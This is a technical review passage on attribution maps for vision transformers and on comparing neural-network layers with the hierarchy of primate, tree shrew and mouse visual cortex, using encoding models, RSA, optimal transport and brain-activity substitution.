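The term $L(X)$ describes what the layer did to this input. The other term measures how the layer's weights would change if the input changed, and it can be large even when the weights are almost constant. For example, let $F(x) = a(x)\,x$ with $a(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Near $x = 1$, the factor $a(x)$ stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the gradient of $F$ varies between about −9 and 11.

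DAVE keeps only $L(X)$ and averages it over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. Some of the GridPG scores that Wróbel and colleagues report are:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 32.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
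| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to attention) | 58.4% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| Chefer-LRP (relevance and attention combined) | 55.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

These figures aren't comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, because Wróbel and colleagues describe GridPG as testing whether the single highest attribution falls in the right place. They were also testing their own method. Some of the competing methods produce one value per patch and others one per pixel, so resolution again varies with the method. Blurred integrated gradients, which did very well on VGG11, would have been a useful comparison.

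Dropping the second term also changes what the map measures. Suppose a patch contributes nothing to the apple score directly but causes the network to attend to the apple. Removing that patch could lower the score a lot, but $L(X)$ treats the attention weights as fixed, so it assigns the patch no attribution. The discarded variation may also not all be noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as an open question whether the noise in gradient maps reflects real features of the network or a limitation of the method.

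Other corrections weight the attention maps by their gradients and keep only the positive values. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) found that absolute values produced maps that could not distinguish between categories, such as an elephant and a snail in the same picture, and that using positive and negative values together did not fully cover the relevant region. Keeping only positive values works better in practice, but as with LRP, it omits evidence against a category.

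Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on most networks when the test was whether the map pointed inside the object's bounding box. Testing against pixel-accurate outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the bounding-box test being too easy. If a box fills 70% of a picture, a random point has a 70% chance of landing inside it. Attention rollout produced stable maps that localised objects poorly, and it gives the same map for every category.

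Evidence on individual transformer layers is scarce. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that in BLIP, a model that matches images with text, maps for single words were more localised in intermediate layers and became diffuse or vanished in later ones, as the gradients approached zero. In any vision transformer that classifies from its class token, the patch tokens can no longer influence the output after the last block, so their gradients there are exactly zero and Grad-CAM has to read them at an earlier point. The final layer can therefore be useless for Grad-CAM in a transformer, although it is the most dependable choice in a convolutional network.

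### Choosing a method and a layer

Input times gradient and integrated gradients, computed at the final convolutional layer, are the best-supported methods for finding which object in a picture raised a convolutional classifier's score, since both localise well there and pass DiFull. Grad-CAM is adequate if the object appears only once. Occlusion at the pixels gives finer detail and measures a real change in the score, although the result depends on the size of the occluding square. Ordinary attribution maps are least useful at middle layers, because gradient noise remains and resolution has already fallen. Attribution at these layers is more informative when applied to named features, as in the circuits built from sparse autoencoders.

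No choice is as well tested for transformers, because Rao and colleagues ran their disconnected grids only on convolutional networks. LRP variants and DAVE localise better than raw gradients, but users should still check that the score falls when the highlighted region is removed.

No family of attribution methods can identify which property a classifier relied on. To find out whether it relied on an apple's redness, a researcher still has to recolour the apple and measure the classifier's score again.

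## Predicting brain recordings from network layers

An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts brain responses from the activations of one network layer. It works like a linear probe, except that the target is a brain measurement instead of a label. Researchers fit one for each pair of layer and brain area and note which layer predicts each area best. If networks and the ventral stream share a hierarchy, the best layer should get deeper from V1 to IT.

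### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. Show images to a person or an animal and record the responses.
2. Run the same images through the network and save the activations of every layer.
3. For each layer and recording site, fit a regression on most of the images.
4. Predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.
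5. Assign to each site, or to each area as a whole, the layer with the highest score.

A recording site can be a single cell next to an electrode or a *voxel*, a small cube of tissue in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, so a voxel's value reflects the activity of many cells over several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head with millisecond precision but locates their source only roughly.

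Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, used ridge regression, a common choice for step 3:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \left\{ \|Y - XW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 \right\}$$

Here $X$ has one row of activations per image, $Y$ has one row of brain responses per image, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which limits how much noise the regression can fit. Raugel and colleagues reduced every layer to 300 principal components, so the regression had the same number of inputs for each layer. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on held-out images, averaged over five splits of the data.

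Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1, because the response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. The highest score that a perfect model could reach is the *noise ceiling*. If the image accounts for a variance of $\sigma_s^2$ in a voxel's response, the noise on a single presentation has a variance of $\sigma_n^2$, and the experimenter averages $r$ presentations, the ceiling is

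$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2/r}}$$

With $\sigma_s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 3$, the ceiling is 0.50 for one presentation and 0.71 for the average of three. A model that scores 0.40 on single presentations reaches 80% of the ceiling and would score 0.57 on the averages.

The ceiling can differ a lot between brain areas. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt et al., 2025) measured *explainable variance*, the share of a cell's response variance that depends on the image rather than on differences between presentations of the same image. In macaques it rose from V2 to anterior IT, but in tree shrews, small mammals closely related to primates, it was highest in V2 and dropped in later areas. A raw score of 0.3 can therefore be excellent in one area and poor in another. But within one recording site, every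 network layer has the same ceiling, so dividing by it doesn't change which layer scores highest.

A network's predictions can also be compared with predictions made from other people's brains. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, predicted each person's responses in a region from the same region in one other person, and separately from the average of all the other participants. The average gives a substantially higher reference score because it contains less noise. A network may still exceed either score, because its activations contain no measurement noise and brain scans do.

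### The original finding and its controls

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks optimised for object recognition predict neural responses in higher visual cortex. In 2015 Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven reported a gradient along the human ventral stream, in which early network layers corresponded to early visual areas and late layers to later ones.

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, tested whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of processing in the brain, in both space and time. They showed 118 photographs of objects to 15 people and to an eight-layer network of AlexNet's type, and compared the responses using representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead of regression. In the fMRI data, low layers resembled only the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain.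 High layers also resembled regions further forward. For the last two layers, the resemblance extended far into inferior temporal cortex and also into parietal cortex, which lies outside the ventral stream. In the MEG data, deeper layers resembled later brain activity.

Cichy and colleagues then repeated the MEG analysis with other versions of the network. A positive correlation in this table means that deeper layers matched the brain later:

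| Training of the network | Correlation between layer number and time of best match |
|---|---|
| Object categories | 0.35 |
| Scene categories | 0.44 |
| Photographs with randomly assigned labels | 0.01 |
| Noise images with randomly assigned labels | 0.04 |
| None (random weights) | −0.6 |

The untrained network still resembled brain activity at every layer, and it matched V1 better than the trained network. But its layers matched the visual areas in the reverse order. The trained network's order therefore depends on training with real categories, not on the arrangement of layers alone. This random-weight control is more informative than a high score from a trained network, because almost any function of the pixels will correlate somewhat with visual cortex.

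### Scenes in the Natural Scenes Dataset

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2026) compares these recordings, again by RSA, with 17 vision transformers from four families: supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

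Averaged over the models, three groups of areas had different depth profiles:

- Early visual areas (V1 to V4) matched the shallowest layers best, and the match declined with depth.
- Ventral areas near the parahippocampal cortex, which respond to the layout of scenes, matched a broad range of layers.
- Lateral occipitotemporal areas, which respond to motion and lie near regions that respond to bodies, matched better with depth and peaked in the deepest layers.

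MAE was the main exception, as its deep layers still matched early visual areas fairly well. Mahaut and Baroni's explanation for iGPT may also apply to MAE, because it too has to output pixels.

These results support an ordering of visual areas by network layer, but not a single line from V1 to the end of the ventral stream. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla describe two routes from early visual cortex, one to the ventral scene areas and the other to the lateral areas. The areas best predicted by the deepest layers include MT, which is selective for motion and which Höfling and colleagues group with the dorsal stream. MT's match to these layers therefore can't mean that it is the last stage of object recognition.

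A simpler explanation for the lateral areas is that they separate scenes with people or animals from scenes without them. This distinction was the strongest pattern that the participants' lateral areas shared. Removing it reduced the agreement between participants by 30.4% there, compared with 8.0% in early areas and 3.7% in ventral ones. Language models given only captions of the photographs matched the lateral areas even better than the vision models did, and much of that match was already present in the language models' first layer. Deep vision layers may therefore match these areas best because they separate animals from everything else, even if they process images no more like the brain than earlier layers do.

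The order also appeared in two other fMRI datasets, which had four and three participants, but the depth profiles were flatter. In the dataset that used isolated objects instead of scenes, the lateral areas no longer stood out.

Raugel and colleagues used regression to predict the same Natural Scenes recordings from the activations of a small DINOv3 model, as part of a study that mainly asked whether the gradients that train a network resemble brain activity. Among the best-predicted third of brain regions, those further from V1 tended to be predicted best by deeper layers. The correlation was 0.35, so distance from V1 accounted for about 12% of the variation in best layer. The reported p value of 0.005 is probably too low if it treats the regions as independent, because neighbouring regions have similar distances and similar responses. In MEG recordings from four other people, shallow layers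 reached their best prediction score earlier than deep ones, which agrees with what Cichy and colleagues found a decade before.

### Better networks with less order

The *brain hierarchy score*, a metric from 2021, is high when a network's layers and the brain's areas correspond in order. It combines encoding models with decoding models, which predict network activations from brain activity. Across 29 pretrained networks, the score fell as recognition accuracy rose. If networks and the brain share this order because they solve the same problem, more accurate networks might be expected to score higher.

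Experiments with altered architectures suggested that the order depends on a single path from input to output and on units that combine information from a broad part of the image, so accuracy itself need not be the cause. Many accurate networks have skip connections, which let information take several paths. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that skip connections keep a transformer's early and late layers similar.

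Yang, Gee and Shi, in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, compared transformers that differed in training and size. Their encoding model learns a weight $\omega_{i,l}$ for every voxel $i$ and layer $l$, with weights that add up to one for each voxel, and encourages neighbouring voxels to use similar layers. The voxel's depth in a network with $L$ layers is then

$$\hat{\iota}_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{l-1}{L-1}\,\omega_{i,l}$$

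To measure the order, they assigned ideal depths of 0 to V1, 0.33 to V2 and V3, 0.66 to a region selective for places and 1 to a region selective for bodies. The *hierarchy slope* is the slope of a line fitted to the measured depths against the ideal ones. It would be 1 if V1 used only the first layer, the body region only the last, and the others fell in proportion. The results for three participants were:

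| Training | Hierarchy slope, from smallest to largest version | Variance explained ($R^2$), same versions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (images and captions) | 0.11, 0.32, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.083, 0.117, 0.131, 0.132 |
| ImageNet labels | 0.39, 0.27 | 0.121, 0.117 |
| SAM (outlining objects) | 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.111, 0.117, 0.120 |
| DINOv2 (without labels) | 0.41, 0.25, 0.16 | 0.128, 0.125, 0.123 |
| MoCo v3 (without labels) | 0.40, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.126, 0.127, 0.124 |
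| MAE (reconstruction) | 0.32, 0.37, 0.20 | 0.128, 0.129, 0.132 |

Only CLIP became more ordered with scale, and much of its increase came from more training data rather than larger models. Its two smallest models have the same architecture but were trained on 1.4 million and 14 million images, and its largest was trained on a billion. In most other families, larger models were less ordered, although MAE improved before it declined. Among the most accurate models, order was also nearly independent of prediction accuracy. The largest CLIP and the largest MAE both explained 0.132 of the variance, but CLIP's slope was 0.53 and MAE's was 0.20.

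A low slope doesn't always mean the order is wrong. If all layers predict a voxel about equally well, its weights spread across them and its depth moves towards 0.5, which flattens the slope. Larger models may have more interchangeable layers. But this can't fully explain the result for the largest DINOv2, where the fitted depth for V1 was 0.76 rather than close to 0.5. The regression apparently relied on low-level information in late layers to predict V1, which is possible because the residual stream can carry that information forward.

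The choice of readout may explain part of the contrast with Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, who found that early areas matched shallow layers in DINOv2 too. A regression can still use low-level properties that barely affect the distances between images, and so barely affect RSA, which compares those distances. The best layers are therefore likely to follow a clearer order with RSA than with regression, at least in networks with a residual stream.

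### Tree shrews and mice

Other mammals offer another test because their visual systems differ in size and organisation. Lanfranchi and colleagues used electrodes to record from five tree shrews while showing them 1,593 images of faces, animals and objects. They reduced each AlexNet layer to 50 principal components and used these to predict each cell's response.

The fourth and fifth convolutional layers predicted V2 best. Researchers associate layers this deep with later areas in primates. FC6, AlexNet's first fully connected layer, was the best match for two groups of areas further forward, which may correspond to primate IT. The order from V2 to the forward areas resembles the primate order, but it starts deeper in the network.

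The best layer does not fully describe these areas. Although FC6 was not the best layer for V2, Lanfranchi and colleagues recovered FC6 features more accurately from V2 than from the forward areas. They also reconstructed the images better from V2, using 100 cells from each area. The best layer for the forward areas was deep, but their scores were low because they responded less consistently. In macaques, by contrast, reconstruction of the same images improved from V2 to anterior IT. Object decoding from tree shrew V2 was about as accurate as from macaque posterior IT, and some tree shrew V2 cells responded selectively to faces. Lanfranchi and colleagues call this a compressed hierarchy.

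The order of network layers matches the order of visual areas even less closely in mice. *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2019) compared six mouse visual areas with VGG16, using responses to 118 photographs from a survey of nearly 60,000 cells. On two similarity measures, all six areas matched the middle layers of the network. V1 matched somewhat shallower layers than the other five areas, which showed no clear order. Shi and colleagues conclude that the areas after V1 work largely in parallel.

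Even the layer that best matches V1 is uncertain. V1 cells have smaller receptive fields than cells in other mouse visual areas, and with one of the two measures, larger input images moved the best-matching layer deeper into VGG16. A match to a shallower layer could therefore reflect smaller receptive fields instead of simpler features. Shi and colleagues also sampled units from VGG16 itself to test how many cells such a comparison needs. About 1,000 were enough to identify the right layer, but a reliable similarity score required about 2,000.

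### How stable is the best layer?

Neighbouring layers usually contain much the same information, so their scores are close. In Raugel and colleagues' MEG analysis, all 12 layers peaked at about the same correlation, 0.079. When scores are this similar, small errors can make a layer far from the true best one score highest.

Suppose a researcher fits encoding models for one voxel to a 12-layer network and tests them on two separate sets of 1,000 images:

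| Layer | Depth | Score on first set | Score on second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.360 | 0.352 |
| 4 | 27% | **0.402** | 0.391 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.399 | 0.398 |
| 8 | 64% | 0.397 | **0.401** |
| 10 | 82% | 0.370 | 0.363 |

The best layer moves from 4 to 8, more than a third of the network, although no score changes by more than 0.011. If the predictions from layers 4 and 8 correlate at 0.95, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.009 on each set, so the differences of 0.005 and 0.010 are compatible with the two layers predicting the voxel equally well. The data do support the weaker conclusion that layers 4 to 8 predict the voxel better than layers 2 and 10.

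Averaging the best layer over repeated measurements doesn't remove the problem. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found the best layer in each recording session and averaged its depth over the sessions:

$$d^* = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L-1}\,\arg\max_{l}\, C_s(l)$$

where $C_s(l)$ is the match with layer $l$ in session $s$ and layers count from 0. If an area matches all layers equally well, noise picks a different layer each time and $d^*$ comes out near 0.5. The area then looks like a middle stage of the hierarchy when it has no preferred stage. This matters most for the ventral scene areas, whose profiles are broad. It is less of a concern for early and lateral areas, because noise pulls their average depths towards the middle and so tends to hide a real order instead of creating one.

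Shi and colleagues marked every layer that they could not distinguish from the best one, so readers see a range of layers instead of a single one. Publishing the full depth profile with its uncertainty serves the same purpose.

### Receptive fields and layer width

A stable order can still come from something other than increasingly complex features. Take an image with four patches whose contrasts $c_1$ to $c_4$ vary independently, and a network whose layers do nothing but add contrasts. Layer 1 contains the four contrasts, layer 2 contains the sums $c_1 + c_2$ and $c_3 + c_4$, and layer 3 contains the total. With unlimited data and no noise, the encoding models would score as follows:

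| Response of the brain cell | Layer 1 (four values) | Layer 2 (two values) | Layer 3 (one value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| $c_1 + c_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a real experiment, with noisy responses and few images, every unnecessary weight adds error to the prediction. When several layers would otherwise predict a cell equally well, the one with the fewest values therefore tends to predict it best. The cell with the smallest receptive field is matched to layer 1, the middle cell to layer 2 and the cell with the largest field to layer 3. The two hierarchies then appear to match perfectly, although no layer computes anything more complex than contrast.

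Several results suggest that receptive fields and width do not fully explain the order. Cichy and colleagues' untrained network had the same theoretical receptive fields and layer widths as the trained one, but the reverse order in time. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found an order in vision transformers, where neither receptive fields nor widths have to change with depth. Raugel and colleagues found one after reducing all layers to the same number of components.

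These controls are incomplete because training changes how far attention actually reaches and how widely activations spread over their dimensions, so layers with the same nominal width can still differ. A better test would compare layers after matching both the area of the image that influences each feature and the number of effective dimensions. Another would include simple contrast measurements at several scales as competing predictors and measure how much each layer improves predictions beyond them.

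### Saturated benchmarks

Researchers also use encoding scores to rank whole networks, assuming that a higher score means a more brain-like model. Höfling and colleagues tested this assumption on 47 image and video models, using fMRI recordings from ten people who watched short video clips. They used one set of clips to choose the best layer for each model and brain region and another set to score it, which avoids selection bias.

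With linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all regions. The benchmark is saturated by this standard, so a higher score no longer shows that a model is more brain-like. This is partly because one person's recordings are a noisy reference. The average of the other participants is harder to match, and Höfling and colleagues suggest that it may be a more meaningful target. RSA scores did not show the same saturation.

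Even below saturation, very different models scored about equally well. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as effectively equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, and most regions had several such models. The leading group included V-JEPA 2 (which learns from video without labels), two versions of CLIP with different architectures, and a model trained to estimate three-dimensional structure. A high score therefore doesn't show which architecture or training made a model resemble the brain.

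Matching layers to the visual hierarchy is also difficult when a model predicts several areas about equally well, as V-JEPA models did for V1 and higher areas with linear prediction. A layer that really resembled V1 should predict other areas only as well as V1 itself does. Höfling and colleagues tested this by using one person's V1 to predict every region of another person's visual cortex, then comparing the resulting list of scores with the list from a network layer. They did the same for the other regions. The lists were highly consistent between people, but no model's list resembled a brain's list as closely as two brains' lists resembled each other. V-JEPA models, which had the highest overall alignment scores, did poorly on this test in most regions.

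### Matching all layers at once

Choosing the best layer separately for each area can assign the same layer to several areas and leave other layers unused. Choosing the best area for each layer instead can give different pairs. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) add that a wide layer may seem similar to everything because it has enough dimensions to fit many different targets.

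Their alternative, *multi-level optimal transport*, finds all the pairs together. *Optimal transport* is a mathematical method for moving a quantity from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. For every pair of layer $\ell$ and area $m$, the method first matches individual units to individual voxels according to how similarly they respond to the images. The cost of the best matching is $C_{\ell m}$. It then looks for shares $P_{\ell m}$ that minimise the total cost of pairing $L$ layers with $M$ areas:

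$$\min_P \sum_{\ell, m} C_{\ell m} P_{\ell m} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{L}, \quad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{M}, \quad P_{\ell m} \ge 0$$

The constraints give every layer the same total share and every area the same total share. For example, three layers and three areas might have these costs:

| Area | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
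| V4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| IT | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Matching each area separately assigns layer 2 to all three areas, at a total cost of 1.21. Optimal transport must use every layer, and its lowest-cost solution pairs V1 with layer 1, V4 with layer 2 and IT with layer 3, for a total of 1.25. If the numbers of layers and areas differ, areas can share a layer. With three layers and two areas, one area might take all of layer 1 and half of layer 2, and the other area the rest.

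Shah and Khosla tested the method on language models, vision transformers and fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They report that it predicted held-out activity as well as separate matching did, or better. They also found that early layers or regions tended to pair with early ones and late with late, an order that the method does not impose and that separate matching often missed.

However, the constraints can make a correspondence look tidier than the data justify. In the example, layers 1 and 3 were matched to their areas only because layer 2 was no longer available, and a change of a few hundredths in the costs could alter the result. The method also has to match every layer to a visual area, even if the layer resembles none of them. Yang and colleagues found that the final layers of DINOv2 and MAE were missing from their map of the brain, but equal shares would still assign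 such layers to an area.

A control by Shah and Khosla shows that the choice of layers can matter little to the score. They shuffled the pairs of layers at random but kept the best matching of units within each pair. For one pair of language models, the average correlation on held-out data fell only from 0.383 to 0.374, and for the pair with the largest difference, it fell from 0.558 to 0.510. The same shuffling would be a useful test of any reported match between network layers and visual areas, because it measures how much worse the prediction gets when the order is wrong.

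## Stricter tests of the comparison with visual cortex

An encoding score measures *shared variance*, the part of a brain response that a regression can predict from a network layer. A layer and a brain area can share variance without performing the same function, so a stricter test must require more than good prediction.

### Networks trained on brain responses

If networks predict V1 to V4 well because both they and the brain process images in a hierarchy, then networks without that hierarchy should predict these areas less well. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training networks on brain recordings instead of object categories.

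They distinguish three kinds of hierarchy. In a *compositional* hierarchy, the features of later areas take more nonlinear steps to compute, which is a version of the claim of order. In an *entailment* hierarchy, computing the features of a later area requires the features of earlier areas, which is a version of the claim of composition. In an *integration* hierarchy, receptive fields grow from one area to the next. This can happen without the other two kinds of hierarchy, because one area can add up contrast over a larger region than another without taking more nonlinear steps.

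The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset and covered about 213,000 trials. Each model consisted of a convolutional network and a *read-out head* for every voxel. The head learns which part of the image affects the voxel and how much weight to give each of the network's features. It can draw on layers throughout the network, so training determines which depth suits each voxel. St-Yves and colleagues compared two designs:

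- In the *single-branch* design, one network supplies the features for all four areas and trains on all of them together.
- In the *multi-branch* design, each area has its own network. The network for V4 trains only on V4 responses and receives no data from V1.

The multi-branch design could still learn a hierarchy. If V4 needed more steps than V1, the V4 branch could rely on its deep layers and the V1 branch on its shallow ones.

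Averaged over participants, the single-branch model predicted 80% of voxels better than a model based on AlexNet. The multi-branch model was about as accurate as the single-branch one in V1 to V3 and more accurate for 68% of voxels in V4. But it also had many more parameters, so St-Yves and colleagues equalised the capacity of the models, after which neither design had a clear advantage.

To find out which layers mattered, they compared predictions from all layers with predictions from the top half alone. If these explain variances of $a_{\text{all}}$ and $a_{\text{top}}$, the unique contribution of the bottom half is

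$$u_{\text{bottom}} = \frac{a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{top}}}{a_{\text{all}}}$$

For example, if all layers together explain 20% of a voxel's variance and the top half alone explains 8%, then 60% of the explained variance is unique to the bottom half. In a compositional hierarchy, this share should fall from V1 to V4.

The test for entailment transfers features between areas. St-Yves and colleagues froze a network trained on area $j$, fitted new read-out heads for area $i$, and compared the accuracy $\rho_v^{(j)}$ for each voxel $v$ with that of a network trained on area $i$ itself:

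$$\Delta_i^j = \big\langle \rho_v^{(j)} - \rho_v^{(i)} \big\rangle_{v \in i}$$

If V4 features require V1 features, a network trained on V4 should predict V1 without loss, while a network trained on V1 should do worse on V4. An index summarises the table of differences on a scale from 0 (no entailment) to 1 (strict entailment).

| | AlexNet | Single-branch | Multi-branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Object categories | V1 to V4 together | Each area separately |
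| Unique contribution of the bottom half | Falls from about 60% in V1 to 30% in V4 | Falls from about 60% in V1 to 30% in V4 | About 75% in V1 to V3, over 90% in V4 |
| Entailment index | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |

Receptive fields grew from V1 to V4 in both brain-trained models. Of the three hierarchies, only integration appeared in every accurate model.

### What equal accuracy implies

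A successful prediction supports a hierarchical mechanism only if a non-hierarchical model would have been less likely to succeed. The multi-branch model succeeded just as well, so the accuracy of AlexNet or the single-branch model is little evidence that V1 to V4 compute their features in sequence.

St-Yves and colleagues also explain why a single branch would still produce an ordered match. V4 has larger receptive fields than V1, so training tends to assign it to deeper layers, which also have more nonlinear steps. In the multi-branch model, each area can have suitable receptive fields without this constraint, and the order disappears.

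This weakens a common interpretation of the original layer-to-area match. In that interpretation, as Peters and colleagues describe it, the areas differ because they are different stages in computing a single final result. St-Yves and colleagues argue that V1 to V4 could instead serve several independent functions.

The result doesn't show that the brain lacks a hierarchy. Inactivating V1 greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4, whereas removing the model's V1 branch would leave the other three branches unaffected. St-Yves and colleagues therefore say that the multi-branch model is obviously wrong as a model of anatomy. Their argument is about what prediction accuracy can establish, and the inactivation experiments are a different kind of evidence.

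The experiment also cannot fully rule out a compositional hierarchy within the multi-branch model. Dividing a network into halves can miss an order within the bottom half, for instance if V1 depends most on the second layer and V4 on the fourth. The branches are not entirely independent, because their first two layers come from a trained AlexNet and stay fixed. Finally, the brain-trained models explained between 37% and 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and area, and the unexplained part could favour one design. The two designs' predictions were so highly correlated that small differences would be enough to decide between them.

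St-Yves and colleagues also applied the transfer test directly to the brain recordings and got an entailment index of 0.0 ± 0.1. They warn that noise makes this number hard to interpret. The experiment covered only V1 to V4, so it does not show whether a model of IT would need the features of earlier areas.

### Running brain activity through VGG-16

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, object to shared variance for another reason. Much of the activity in an area may have nothing to do with recognising objects, so a layer can predict that activity without playing the same part in recognition. They propose that if a layer corresponds to an area, the network should still reach the right answer when the area's activity replaces the layer's activations.

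They split the classifier VGG-16 at layer $q$ into a first part $g_q$ and a second part $g'_q$. For an image $x$ that evokes brain activity $b$, the normal output and the substituted output are

$$P_{\text{image}} = g'_q\big(g_q(x)\big), \qquad P_{\text{brain}} = g'_q(W b)$$

where $W$ is a linear mapping from brain activity to the layer's activations. Sexton and Love fitted $W$ on some images and tested it on others. In the test, the second part of the network had to name the object without receiving the image. An encoding model predicts the brain from the network, whereas this method goes the other way and judges the result by the network's decision.

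Sexton and Love used two human fMRI datasets and one set of electrode recordings from macaques. Activity from human early visual cortex, including V1, drove the network's recognition best when fed into late layers, as did activity from areas further along the ventral stream. The macaque data covered only V4 and IT. The images shown to the macaques did not fit the network's categories well, so Sexton and Love measured how closely the network's output from brain activity matched its output from the image. For both areas, the match was again best when activity was fed into late layers, although a conventional shared-variance analysis of the same recordings gave the usual pairing of V4 with earlier layers and IT with later ones.

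Sexton and Love conclude that every stage of the ventral stream contains high-level information about object category. This challenges the claim of order, under which category should become readable only in later areas.

The network's training contributes to these results. One of the fMRI datasets had 1,916 images from 958 categories, so ordinary classifiers had at most one or two training examples of each category, and they performed at chance on the brain data. A mapping into a late layer of VGG-16 could do better because the layer already places related images near one another. The mapping even worked for categories that Sexton and Love had left out when fitting it.

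### Noise and the early layers

One objection is that fMRI data might contain too little detail to replace an early layer. At the image size Sexton and Love used, the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 262,144 values, and a linear mapping from 1,000 voxels can cover at most 1,000 dimensions of that space. A late layer may need less detail, so the same voxels could replace it successfully even if they came from V1.

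Sexton and Love reply that researchers have not established a correspondence between V1 and an early layer unless V1 recordings are good enough to replace that layer. As a control, Sexton and Love also replaced the brain activity with 1,200 numbers computed from each image's pixels. These numbers worked best at the earliest layers, so the method does not inherently favor late layers, and an early layer can work with a limited number of inputs.

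The first reply is a good argument against the claim that V1 matches an early layer, but it doesn't support the claim that V1 matches a late one. If the recordings are too noisy to test the early layers, they can't show whether early or late layers match V1 better. The pixel control also used inputs without measurement noise. Adding noise to them until they were as unreliable as fMRI responses would test whether early layers still match them best.

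Sexton and Love added random noise to different layers and measured the error in the last convolutional layer. The error was much larger when they added the noise just before that layer than when they added it further back, so the network seemed to correct errors along the way. This contradicts another version of the objection, that errors introduced at an early layer have more layers in which to grow.

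However, random noise is easier to correct than the errors of a linear mapping. If nine units have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging them reduces this to about 0.33, but averaging does not reduce an error that all nine share. A mapping from blurred fMRI data may make shared errors, for example by missing every fine edge in a region. Adding errors that resemble those of the fitted mapping would be a better test.

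The information that V1 provides may also not be about category in the usual sense. Aeroplanes often appear against a uniform blue sky, so a mapping could learn to turn a lack of edges in V1 into the late-layer pattern for an aeroplane. Two other human studies suggest that category information in early areas is more limited when the images make such shortcuts harder:

- In *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain*, 25 people viewed objects at different locations. A classifier could recognise the category regardless of location from V4 and the lateral occipital complex, but not from V1, V2 or V3.
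- *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compared shape with category using RSA. From V1 to the front of ventral temporal cortex, the score for category rose from −6% to 40%, while the score for shape fell from 18% to 10%.

The result for location is more relevant, because RSA can miss a category signal that accounts for little of the variance. The location result supports the claim of order for category information that tolerates a change of position. V1 could still contain category information tied to a particular position, which would be enough to drive VGG-16 on photographs with the object near the centre.

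A simulation could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could compute the responses of model V1 cells that receive no feedback, average them into voxels, add realistic noise and substitute them into VGG-16. If late layers still worked best, the result for human V1 could be explained without a high-level signal.

### Is substitution a causal test?

Sexton and Love do intervene, but on VGG-16 rather than the brain. The experiment shows that V1 activity, after a linear mapping, is enough to produce a correct decision in the network. The rest of the brain may never use that information. Probes have the same problem, because a property can be decodable without being used.

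Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, consider the method an advance over correlation because it tests whether a signal works inside a system that performs a task. They compare it to a standard method in biology of taking a part out of an organism and studying how it works elsewhere. But they point out that the method depends entirely on the mapping, and conclude that it doesn't yet provide a causal explanation of how the brain recognises objects.

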